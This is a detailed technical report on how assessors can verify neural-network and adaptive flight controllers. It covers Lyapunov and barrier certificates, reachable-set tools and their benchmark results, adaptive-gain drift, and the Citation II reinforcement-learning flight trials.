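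The most important limitation is that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a stable loop may fail it. The sector from 0 to v includes the line w = 0, so the proof must also hold for a network whose activations always return zero. Any linear path left in the controller must then keep the aircraft stable by itself. An ordinary feedforward network has no such path, so it cannot pass this test on an airframe that is unstable without control.

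In a small example from Calafiore and El Ghaoui, the plant's state grows by 20 per cent per step without control. Their controller has two hidden units that feed back into each other, and its activations are leaky ReLUs, which pass positive values in full and half of each negative value. The sector therefore starts at v/2 instead of 0, and the certificate exists. With ordinary ReLUs, the controller still works, shrinking the state to a fifth of its size at every step, but it would fail the test because the sector would include zero.

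The test's bounds can be loose even when it succeeds. For the leaky version, the certificate limits the total cost of a trajectory to 1.30 times the square of the starting state, while the exact cost is 1.07 times the square. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that the controller is unstable. The assessor can try tighter sectors that hold only within a certain region. For example, if a tanh unit's weighted sum stays between −1 and 1, its output is at least 76 per cent of the sum, but the proof must also show that the sum stays in that range.

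### Exact descriptions with sums of squares

Detailleur and colleagues avoid the looseness of sectors by describing each ReLU exactly:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w (w − v) = 0

Only the ReLU satisfies all three conditions. The proof then requires V to fall at each step by at least the squared size of the state. A computer shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in the one-activation example above. Finding that sum is again a semidefinite program, and the method allows polynomial aircraft models and more flexible choices of V.

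The first example is a cart on a spring with a nonlinear damper. Its controller has two smooth units that resemble ReLUs, and the program proved stability from every starting state. The second example is the plant with the limited input described earlier. Its network has two layers of five ReLUs, plus two more that limit the output, and was trained on 62,500 samples of a conventional optimising controller. The proof covers a region that the algorithm enlarged over seven rounds. This region is smaller than the one where the conventional controller works, but includes some states where that controller does not work.

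The computation required rises steeply with the number of units. A complete sixth-order polynomial for the second example would need a matrix with about 5,500 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues kept only some of the terms. For a network with 128 hidden units, the full matrix would have about 3 million rows. Deciding stability is in general NP-hard, even for a network with a single neuron, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

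### Learned Lyapunov functions and network verifiers

A second network can serve as the Lyapunov function, V. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train the controller and V together. During training, a quick search looks for states where V fails to fall, and the training then corrects these failures. The search can miss states, so a separate program, α,β-CROWN, has to prove the result afterwards. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes this work, from MIT and other institutions, for a general audience.

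*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program proves that a function F is positive throughout a box of states. The program replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines that lie above and below it, then calculates a guaranteed lower bound for F. If the bound is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again.

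For F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 with x between −1 and 1, using zero as the lower line for the ReLU gives a guaranteed minimum of −0.4, which doesn't prove that F is positive. Splitting the range into two boxes at x = 0 makes the ReLU exactly 0 in one and exactly x in the other, and the minimum is then 0.1 in both. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such boxes at a time. Li and colleagues argue that older exact solvers scale poorly because they make little use of this parallelism.

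Yang and colleagues verify that every state in a chosen box meets one of two conditions. Either V falls by a fixed fraction κ and the next state is still in the box, or V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region they claim. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then claimed only the largest region inside it bounded by a single value of V. In one simple example, the new condition certifies a whole square, which is 27 per cent larger than the circle inside it that earlier methods certify.

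Near the steady condition, V and the amount it decreases per step both approach zero, and approximate bounds can't prove that V is still decreasing. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their sample program requires V to shrink by 10 per cent per step, to within one millionth. This proves that V ends up below one hundred-thousandth, but not that it reaches zero. An assessor can usually accept this if such a small V corresponds to negligible motion of the aircraft.

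The examples in these papers are small by the standards of flight control:

| Method | Plant | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors, Junnarkar and colleagues | Rigid rod on a cart, 2 states | 16 units, 2 stored values | Disk margin of 0.353 |
| Sectors, Calafiore and El Ghaoui | Unstable, 1 state | 2 units | Stability from every state and a bound on cost |
| Sums of squares, Detailleur and colleagues | Cart with spring and damper, 2 states | 2 units | Stability from every state |
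| Sums of squares, Detailleur and colleagues | Unstable with limited input, 2 states | 12 units | Stability within a region |
| Network verifier, Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, path-tracking vehicle, drone moving in a vertical plane | Separate networks for control and, where needed, for estimating the state | Stability within a region |

The papers on sectors and sums of squares report no computing times, so an assessor can't use them to predict how long a proof for a real flight controller would take. Li and colleagues' method looks the most promising for nonlinear aircraft models because it accepts almost any function a computer can evaluate. It can become slow as the number of states grows, since the program may have to split the box along each one. Estimating the state from sensor readings doubles the number of states, because the proof must also cover the estimation errors.

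Only the first of the five results in the table includes a margin. Yang and colleagues assume an exact model with no disturbances, and Mobility Engineering Tech lists strong gusts as future work. An assessor could add a gain margin by treating the gain as another input to the verifier and requiring V to fall for every factor between 0.5 and 2. Adding a delay takes more computation because each stored command is another state, and a delay of 0.1 seconds at 100 steps per second requires ten stored commands.

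### Certificates learned from recorded flights

An assessor without the weights could try to learn a Lyapunov function from flight records alone. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, tried this with public altitude data from a Scandinavian Airlines flight that hit severe turbulence in 2024. A small network fits a quadratic Lyapunov function to the altitude error and its rate of change. The method found a "certificate" for normal flight and for the onset of the incident, but not for the loss of altitude that followed.

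Evidence from flight data is much weaker than a proof from the network's weights, partly because the data cover only the states the aircraft visited, while the proof covers every state in the region, including those nobody has flown.

The condition itself is also too weak. The standard definition of stability under disturbances requires V to fall whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Shen requires only that V rise no faster than some constant ε. After the fit, the method sets ε to the largest rise in the data, so any finite recording satisfies the condition, even one of a diverging aircraft. ε was 4.89 for normal flight and 2.35 at the onset of the incident. The lower value does not mean that the aircraft was more stable then, because halving V would halve ε without changing the flight.

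The failure to find a certificate during the loss of altitude is also inconclusive. The network's weights diverged in training, and Shen acknowledges that this does not show the aircraft was unstable. The data would also have missed any fast instability, because Shen resampled them at 30-second intervals and the short-period mode of an aircraft like the Citation completes a cycle in about four seconds.

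## Proving limits on the aircraft's motion

A stability proof shows that the aircraft returns to its steady condition, but it may still exceed a limit on the way or take too long. To prove that the angle of attack never exceeds 15 degrees, or that the pitch rate settles within five seconds, an assessor has to bound the whole motion. With the network's weights and an aircraft model, a computer can do this by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft can reach from given starting states within a given time.

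### Calculating a reachable set

Computing the exact set is usually impractical for a nonlinear aircraft with a neural network, so the program calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. Enclose the starting states in a box, with a lowest and highest value for each state.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over the whole box.
3. Apply the aircraft model for one control period, allowing every state in the box, every output within the bounds and every permitted disturbance. Enclose the results in a new box.
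4. Repeat from step 2 with the new box until the required time is up.
5. Compare the boxes with the limit.

The network verifier from the previous section can do steps 2 and 3 together. Li and colleagues treat the network and the aircraft model as one calculation and bound its result directly.

The comparison depends on the requirement. For a limit on angle of attack, every box must stay below the limit. For settling within five seconds, every box from five seconds on must lie inside the permitted band. For overshoot, the program includes the command as a constant extra state and checks that the pitch rate never passes the command.

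The boxes describe the motion only at the end of each control period. If the requirement applies at every moment, the program also has to enclose the motion between those times.

If the boxes meet the requirement, so does every motion of the model. If a box crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the part beyond the limit may contain no state the aircraft can reach. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) stress in *Closing the Loop* that such a result does not mean the system is unsafe. To prove a violation, a tool has to find an actual motion that breaks the limit.

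### Why the bounds grow

Suppose the state x changes at each step to

x′ = x + 0.1u

and a small ReLU network computes u = 2r(−x) − 2r(x), where r is the ReLU function. This equals −2x for every x, so the true rule is x′ = 0.8x, and the range from −1 to 1 shrinks to [−0.8, 0.8].

A program that bounds the network separately computes that u is between −2 and 2. It then adds 0.1u to x as if the two were independent, and gets [−1.2, 1.2]. The upper end would require x = 1 and u = 2 at the same time, but the network's output at x = 1 is −2. The error compounds at every step. After ten steps, the bound is 6.2, which suggests that the loop is diverging, but the real loop is settling and the true set reaches only 0.11.

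Keeping track of how u depends on x removes most of this error. On [−1, 1], r(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and r(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Combining these bounds puts u between −2x − 1 and −2x + 1, so x′ lies between 0.8x − 0.1 and 0.8x + 0.1. These limits on x′ account for the feedback cancelling part of x, as it does in the real loop.

| Method | Bound after one step | Bound after ten steps |
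|---|---|---|
| x and u treated as independent | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| u bounded by lines that depend on x | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Same lines, with the range split at x = 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

Splitting gives the exact answer here because neither hidden unit switches within either half. With 12 states, however, halving the range of each produces 4,096 boxes.

Rotation is a second source of growth in the computed set. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but a program that replaces the set with a new box after each turn computes a set 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It matters for aircraft because an oscillation such as the short period rotates the set of angles of attack and pitch rates, although damping also shrinks it.

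Tools reduce wrapping by using shapes that can turn with the set. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have slanted and curved sides. Others use Taylor models, which describe each state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error range. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues introduce, normally uses upright boxes. Where the check fails, it bounds the later states by linear functions of the starting state, which preserves their dependence on that state across many steps.

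Neither approach is always better. On a model of a turning vehicle with four states, CORA finished in 13 seconds and CLIPPER in 79, probably because the vehicle's heading rotates the set. On a model with 12 states, CLIPPER computed the sets in 15 seconds and CORA's result was inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation, which rises with the number of states and the size of the network.

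### Barrier functions

A reachable-set calculation covers a fixed time, but it can sometimes prove a limit that holds for all time. If a later box fits inside an earlier one and the model does not change with time, the aircraft can never leave the region covered by the earlier box and those computed after it, up to the later one. In the example above, the line bounds give [−0.9, 0.9] after one step. This fits inside the starting range, so x never leaves [−1, 1].

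A barrier function gives a proof without a time limit directly. It is a formula B that assigns a number to each state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, list three conditions, which in a slightly simplified form are:

- B is zero or more at every starting state.
- B is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or more, Ḃ + cB ≥ 0, where Ḃ is the rate of change of B and c is a positive constant.

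The third condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, B can't fall any further, so the aircraft never enters the unsafe states.

Suppose the angle of attack must stay within 10 degrees of trim. In a simplified aircraft, its departure from trim, α, changes at the pitch rate q, and

q̇ = −4α − n(q)

where −4α is the airframe's tendency to turn back into the airflow, and n(q) is damping supplied by a network. The obvious candidate, B = 10 − |α|, fails. If α is 10 degrees and the nose is still rising, B is zero and falling. The barrier has to take the pitch rate into account:

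B = 400 − 4α² − q²

B is negative in any state with α beyond 10 degrees. Every start within 8 degrees and 12 degrees per second gives B ≥ 0, because 4 × 64 + 144 = 400. The rate of change is Ḃ = 2q n(q). If the network's output n(q) has the same sign as q, Ḃ is never negative and the third condition holds. The assessor therefore needs to verify only the sign of the network's output to prove that the limit holds forever.

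This proof doesn't give a settling time, so an assessor who needs one still has to calculate reachable sets or a rate of decay. The Lyapunov regions in the previous section are also barriers, because no motion can leave them.

Finding and checking a barrier is much harder for a realistic aircraft. Henzinger and colleagues explain that the number of points in a simple grid check grows exponentially with the number of state variables, just as the grid of test queries grew with the number of inputs. One remedy is to check the barrier's conditions during flight, only around the states the aircraft is about to reach.

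### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks began with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. To save memory, its developers tried replacing a large table of turn advisories with 45 networks of 300 hidden units each. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex algorithm to prove properties of these networks. A typical property is that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

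*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that such a proof covers every input in a region, but only for a single moment. The proof does not show that the turn is early enough or that the next advisory won't reverse it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) adds that engineers usually can't write a complete specification for the network itself. But they can state what the whole system must do, which here is to avoid a collision.

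Bak and Tran checked the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They divided the possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards in one-second steps to see whether any could start from outside the system's range.

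The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the cases with the original networks also produced collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. These were early prototype networks, so the result is not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. But it shows that networks that behave sensibly at single moments can still cause a collision.

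Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search at finding extreme cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million simulations, no collision involved an own-aircraft speed above 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then limited the speed of their own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that no collision occurs. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It checks for a collision only once a second, and in that time two aircraft approaching head-on can close by 2,400 feet, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks. The proof also applies only to a modified system, which rounds positions to 250 feet,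 speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before the networks receive them.

The rounding is useful when the weights are secret, because it turns the controller into a finite table and the assessor only has to run the network on each entry. The size and type of network don't matter, provided it has no memory. The grid of queries described earlier needed a limit on how sharply the output could change between points. Rounding the inputs in service removes that need, because the network never receives an input between the points. The supplier has to install the rounding in the aircraft, though, and in a pitch controller it would make the elevator command jump from one value to the next. The team would have to measure handling qualities again with the rounding in place.

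### Results of the yearly competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. In its category for neural-network control systems, all the tools run on the same server. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. Five of these involve aircraft or spacecraft:

| Benchmark | States | Network | Time covered | Result |
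|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | At most 1,000 units | 2 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved a violation in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved the requirement in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach was inconclusive |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement in 3 to 7 s |
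| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks with 5 layers of 20 | 10 s | Proofs for slow descents and violations for fast ones, all in under 0.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach were inconclusive |

The fourth tool, immrax, has no listed result for four of these. For attitude control, the text reports a proof but the results table lists a violation. CROWN-Reach has no listed result for docking.

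The airplane benchmark is hardly an aircraft model, though it sounds the most relevant to flight control. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1. The network commands forces and moments directly instead of moving control surfaces, and the model leaves out stall and the effect of angle of attack on lift. All three tools showed that the controller breaks its limits, so the benchmark has yet to produce a proof of safe flight.

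The quadrotor result is stronger. The drone must climb to within 6 centimetres of a height of 1 metre in five seconds. CROWN-Reach proved this by dividing the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting range a hundred times smaller in each position and velocity. Even the full range is narrow, because the drone always starts exactly level and not rotating.

Some of the violations reveal little about the networks. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically. At the two fastest descent rates, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, an aircraft starting at the lowest height would break this limit even with the strongest climb the benchmark permits, so no controller could meet the requirement. An assessor should check that a requirement is achievable before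 blaming the network for failing it.

The docking benchmark has only four states but remains unsolved. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, which is nonlinear because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

The benchmark of a cart balancing a pole also matters for flight control. Its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps, and each step can add error. CORA was the only tool to produce a proof, and only after all the starting ranges were narrowed to 40 per cent of their original width. In five seconds, Jansen's controller for the Citation would also take 500 steps, while the quadrotor's takes 50.

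The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with a conventionally trained network but only 2.3 seconds with one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. A developer who plans to submit a proof should therefore choose the training method with the proof in mind.

The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts hardly changed. Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 problems from nine of these benchmarks, simplified to advance in fixed time steps. CLIPPER solved 10 problems, more than any other tool. None of the six solved the quadrotor or docking problem, although CORA had solved the competition's version of the quadrotor problem.

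### What a proof covers

A reachable-set proof applies to one aircraft model, one set of network weights, one set of starting states and one length of time. It no longer applies if the supplier retrains the network, and if a gust puts the aircraft outside the starting set, it doesn't cover the motion that follows.

The result also depends on the controller's timing. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, the controller updates every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation with the same network. The assessor therefore has to use the update rate and computing delay of the installed system.

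Flight data have to show that the model is accurate enough. The proof can allow for model error up to a stated size by adding it at every step. In the earlier example, if x′ = 0.8x + w and the error w is never larger than 0.05, the bound on x settles at 0.25 instead of zero. The team can compare each recorded flight with the model to test the assumption that errors stay within 0.05. A single larger error would invalidate the proof, and even many flights without one would only support the assumption, not prove it. A larger allowance is less likely to be exceeded but widens the reachable set, perhaps beyond the limit.

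### How far the methods are from a full-envelope model

Current methods do not scale to a full-envelope aircraft model. The main obstacles are the number of states, the range of each state and the number of control steps. Network size is less of an obstacle, because Jansen's network has 128 hidden units and the quadrotor's has 192.

A proof for a rigid aircraft has to cover nine of the usual 12 states, because the aircraft's motion doesn't depend on its heading or its position over the ground. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives a billion boxes. CROWN-Reach averaged 3.4 seconds per box on the quadrotor, so at that rate the competition's server would take about 107 years. A thousand servers could finish in about six weeks, but ten parts are probably too few. If the speed ranges from 60 to 140 metres per second, each part is 8 metres per second wide, compared with 0.4 for forward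 speed in the quadrotor proof. This rough estimate also leaves out actuator states, the aerodynamic tables of a real aircraft and the tenfold increase in control steps.

A more realistic aim is to prove limits for short pitch manoeuvres at selected speeds, altitudes and loadings, modelling only the states that matter to those manoeuvres. A worst-case search can help choose the conditions. None of the competition's benchmarks includes such a proof for an aircraft with realistic aerodynamics, so an applicant would have to demonstrate that the method works before relying on it. Simulation and flight tests would still have to cover the conditions between the selected ones.

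## Assessing controllers that keep learning in flight

The measurements and proofs described so far apply to one set of parameters. An adaptive controller changes its parameters as it learns, so its stability margin can shrink during a flight even if nothing happens to the aircraft. The assessor therefore has to treat the learning rule as part of the closed loop, along with the actuators and sensors.

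### How noise uses up a margin

Suppose an aircraft's deviation x from its commanded pitch angle follows ẋ = ax + u, where nobody knows a. The controller applies u = −kx and raises its own gain k at the rate

k̇ = γx²

where γ is the learning rate. This rule has an attractive stability proof. For any constant k* larger than a, take the Lyapunov function V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ). Its rate of change works out to (a − k*)x², which is never positive. The controller therefore stabilises every aircraft of this form without knowing a.

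The proof assumes perfect measurements and no delay. If a is zero, the system is the simple pitch loop from the margin tests, whose delay margin is π/(2k). Suppose x is in degrees and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. Even when the aircraft is exactly on target, the measured x² averages 0.01. With γ = 10, the noise raises k by about 0.1 per second, and k never falls because x² is never negative. In 150 seconds k goes from 5 to 20, and the delay margin falls from 0.314 to 0.079 seconds.

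If the loop contains a delay of 0.1 seconds, it becomes unstable when k reaches 15.7, after 107 seconds. The growing oscillation then increases x², which raises k even faster. The pilot may get no warning, because a higher gain makes the aircraft track more tightly until shortly before it starts to oscillate.

Manoeuvres also raise the gain. Without noise or delay, a disturbance of size x₀ that dies away adds γx₀² to k². Starting from k = 5, a disturbance of 1 degree raises k to 5.9 and leaves a delay margin of 0.27 seconds, while one of 5 degrees raises k to 16.6 and leaves a margin of 0.09 seconds. After 38 disturbances of 1 degree each, k is above 20. A test result therefore depends on what the aircraft did earlier in the flight.

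The margin test can change the margin. A test signal that keeps x swinging half a degree each way raises k by 1.25 per second, so a 20-second run that starts with k at 5 ends with k at 30. The supplier should provide a switch that stops the learning, so the team can measure the margin at recorded parameter values. The team then has to repeat the test with the learning on, because testing with it off leaves out the dynamics of the learning rule.

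### The X-15, the Rohrs examples and the F-15

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew with an adaptive controller in the 1960s. The controller kept its gains as high as it could and lowered them when it detected a small, characteristic oscillation in the control loop. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, the aircraft drifted off its heading at very high altitude and entered a spin. It came out of the spin into a steep dive and began to oscillate violently in pitch. The control surfaces became more powerful as the air got denser, but the controller failed to reduce the pitch gain. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

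The adaptive controller had worked on many earlier flights, and it did not start this chain of events. But its rule relied on one particular sign that the gain was too high, and the rule failed once the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed. An assessor should therefore test a learning rule with the actuators at their limits, even if the controller is meant to avoid those limits.

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could become unstable in ordinary conditions. Their best-known example has a simple plant, 2/(s + 1), and a controller that needs a feedback gain of 1. The real plant also contains a fast, well-damped lag that the designer left out:

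229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

With a fixed gain, this omission is harmless because the loop stays stable until the gain reaches about 17, a gain margin of almost 25 decibels. But a small persistent oscillation in the measurement made the adaptive gain drift upwards past this limit. The proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed a plant without this lag and measurements without disturbances.

NASA's neural-network programme on the F-15 added tools that estimate confidence during flight. One uses the uncertainty in the weights to put an error bar on the network's output. A wide error bar means that recent data have not settled the weights. A narrow one is weaker evidence of safety, because it reflects how well the weights fit the data, not whether the loop is stable. In the pitch example, k could drift to 20 with very little uncertainty about its value. Pilots should also take part in the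 tests, because they adapt too, and pilot and controller can react to each other's changes, as when the pilot's corrections sustained the roll oscillations in the F-15 programme.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers have several ways to stop or slow this kind of drift. To compare their drawbacks, suppose that damage suddenly makes the aircraft in the pitch example unstable, with a = 7, while k is still 5. The deviation grows until k passes 7. If it starts very small, it peaks at about (7 − 5)/√γ, or 0.63 degrees when γ is 10.

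| Remedy | Time for noise to raise k from 5 to 20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 s | |
| Dead zone: no learning while the measured x is below 0.3 degrees | About 85 min | Learning never reduces errors smaller than 0.3 degrees |
| Slower learning: γ = 1 | 25 min | The peak after damage rises from 0.63 to 2 degrees |
| Filtered measurement: a 0.1-second lag on x before the learning rule | About 50 min | Learning reacts later to real changes |
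| Leakage: subtract 0.05(k − 5) from k̇ | Never; k settles near 7 | The controller gradually forgets what it learned, so some error must persist to hold k up |
| Parameter limit: k at most 8 | Never; the delay margin stays above 0.19 s | The controller can't stabilise an aircraft that needs a higher gain |

The filter's figure assumes 100 measurements per second with independent noise. The dead zone's figure assumes normally distributed noise, which exceeds 0.3 degrees about once in 370 measurements. A steady error larger than 0.3 degrees would fall outside the dead zone and raise k much faster than the noise does.

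Only leakage and the parameter limit stop the noise from raising k indefinitely, and only the parameter limit sets a maximum that holds for every disturbance. The limit is also the easiest to verify, because a few lines of code can enforce it whatever the learning rule does. But the designer has to decide in advance how much damage the controller should handle.

Engineers can also filter the learned correction before it reaches the control surfaces, so the controller can learn quickly without putting fast movements into the command. But the controller can't correct disturbances faster than the filter allows, and the filter's lag reduces the phase margin.

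### Returning to a simpler controller

NASA tested this last approach, called L1 adaptive control, on AirSTAR, a facility for flying a jet-powered scale model of an airliner. A research pilot flew the model from a ground station while engineers deliberately reduced its stability. If the adaptive controller performed badly, the pilot could revert to a simpler mode that linked the stick directly to the control surfaces. A safety pilot watching the model from the ground could also take over by radio.

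These reversion modes let the team test conditions that would have been too dangerous on a crewed aircraft. For reversion to work, the simpler mode must not use any learned parameters, and the pilot must be able to fly the aircraft in the state the adaptive controller leaves it in. If software injects the destabilising changes into a model, the team can remove them at the moment of reversion, whereas physical damage to an aircraft would remain. The next section covers formal schemes for switching to a backup.

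### Online reinforcement learning on a Citation II

DLR and Delft University of Technology have tested online reinforcement learning on a crewed Citation II aircraft that Delft operates. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe a controller that begins each trial with no model of the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds it moves the control surfaces in a set pattern, without feedback, and fits a linear model to the response. It then closes the loop and chooses commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared tracking error and control effort, plus a discounted estimate of that sum's future values. The flight computer updates the model 1,000 times a second and that estimate 20 times a second.

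The model relies mostly on very recent data. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists a forgetting factor of about 0.996 for pitch, so each update reduces the weight of older data by about 0.4 per cent. At 1,000 updates a second, data lose most of their influence after about a quarter of a second. In steady flight, the recent data would contain almost no information about how the control surfaces affect the aircraft, so the team added a small, continuous oscillation to the commands. An assessor has to include this oscillation when evaluating ride quality and actuator wear, and check what happens to the model if the oscillation stops.

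#### Steps before the first flight

Weiser, Milz and colleagues, in *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, describe how the team prepared this controller and several others for flight:

1. Automated simulations checked that each controller switched on without a jolt, followed step commands and recovered from gusts.
2. Further simulations varied the aircraft model. For the learning controller, a search looked for the combination of modelling errors that most degraded tracking, and the engineers then retuned the controller against that case.
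3. Pilots flew simulations to rehearse the tests, including switching controllers on and off.
4. On the ground, with the aircraft powered up, engineers moved the angle-of-attack and sideslip vanes by hand and checked that the control surfaces responded in the right direction. They also held a command until the surfaces reached their limits and then reversed it. The final software had to pass the full ground test before each flight.
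5. In flight, the team began with simple identification manoeuvres before moving on to learning, then to learning with the landing gear or flaps extended. They left at least two days between flights to analyse problems.

The controller learned to control only one axis at a time, pitch or roll, while the surfaces for the other axis stayed at their trimmed positions. A safety pilot could disengage it at any time. The controller moved the surfaces through the autopilot's motors, whose limited power restricted the harm it could do. The team could not calculate the loads beforehand because they had no structural model of the aircraft, so they watched the airframe for suspicious vibration during the tests.

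Konatala and colleagues had planned to test the real flight hardware with a simulated aircraft, but they skipped this step because the aircraft model was not available in the required form. The ground tests used the real hardware but did not close the loop, since the aircraft was not moving. The first closed-loop test of the complete system therefore took place in the air.

The three papers give no numerical criteria for aborting a trial, which left the decision to the crew. An assessor should ask for limits on bank angle, load factor, control-surface oscillation and the learned parameters. A parameter limit can trigger an abort before the aircraft's motion shows any problem.

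#### Results of the trials

Between November 2022 and December 2023, the team flew 36 trials. In the first ten, the controller learned in separate stages and froze each result before starting the next. In the remaining trials, it kept learning throughout.

| Type of trial | Trials | Did not meet the specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in separate stages | 10 | 5 |
| Continuous learning, gear and flaps fixed during the trial | 20 | 0 |
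| Continuous learning, gear or flaps moved during the trial | 6 | 2 |

The team was also correcting problems as it went, such as learning periods that were too short, so the improvement after the first ten trials is not evidence that continuous learning is inherently safer.

In two of the early failures, the controller learned model parameters with the wrong sign. If the estimated elevator effectiveness has the wrong sign, the controller's corrections add to every error. No stability margin covers this, because the sign error reverses the loop's gain instead of changing its size. Constraining the sign of the estimate would prevent this fault. The controller would then need some prior knowledge of the aircraft, but only the direction in which the elevator works, which is hardly in doubt.

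Both later failures occurred when the pilots extended the flaps in stages to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning, a sequence the team tried only twice. Moving the flaps to 15 degrees and back caused no failure in three attempts, and neither did lowering and raising the landing gear once. With the flaps already at 40 degrees when learning began, the controller met the specifications, although the tracking oscillated slightly. These results suggest that the failures came from moving the flaps to and from 40 degrees during learning, a problem that a test at fixed flap settings would not reveal.

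In flight tests by Konatala and colleagues, the learned parameters differed most between the normal configuration and 40 degrees of flap, so the controller did adapt. The trials do not show that the aircraft needed this adaptation, because the team did not repeat a flap change with learning switched off. A fixed controller might have performed just as well with 15 degrees of flap.

The test cards allowed 110 to 140 seconds for each trial, and the team reset all parameters after each one. In the pitch example, noise takes 150 seconds to reduce the delay margin by three-quarters, so trials of this length could easily miss a similar drift. The trials also covered a narrow range of speeds, 91 to 106 metres per second. In simulations at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second, tracking varied enough that the engineers scheduled one of the controller's settings with airspeed and altitude, much as they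 would schedule a conventional gain.

The team left four of the project's 15 design specifications untested: turbulence rejection, limits on rise time and overshoot, tolerance of an engine failure, and handling qualities. The flights are good evidence that a controller can learn to follow pitch-rate and roll-rate commands on a real aircraft within a minute or so. But the team developed the controller mainly to tolerate failures, and the flights give almost no evidence about whether it would save a damaged aircraft.

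### Level 1 at 64 simulated flight conditions

The Citation X controller of Andrianantara and colleagues relies less on learning, because a conventional controller with fixed gains works alongside the adaptive parts. One adaptive part estimates a local model of the aircraft, and a neural network corrects the remaining error. The reported Level 1 results cover 64 cruise conditions, from 1,500 to 12,200 metres, but all at one mass and one centre of gravity. The simulations also included gusts, moderate turbulence and the loss of half the elevator's effectiveness, but no test of gain or delay margins.

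The fitted short-period frequencies lie between 4.31 and 5.27 radians per second. The paper's table of Level 1 requirements gives an upper limit of 2, which all of these results would fail. However, its chart places them all inside the Level 1 region. The table is probably wrong, since Jansen's limits from the same standard include no maximum. An authority would still need the applicant to resolve the contradiction before accepting the result.

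Even with the right limits, a fitted model describes an adaptive controller only during the manoeuvre that supplied the data. Andrianantara and colleagues found that a higher network gain and faster learning improved tracking in calm air but could make the controller diverge in gusts and turbulence, so they chose a compromise between tracking and stability. The assessor should therefore repeat the handling-quality measurements after long periods of turbulence, when the weights may have changed most.

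The stability proof is not conclusive because it drops the term for errors in the estimated model. The justification is that these errors shrink to zero if the estimation works correctly, but noise and unmodelled dynamics can prevent that, as they did in the Rohrs examples.

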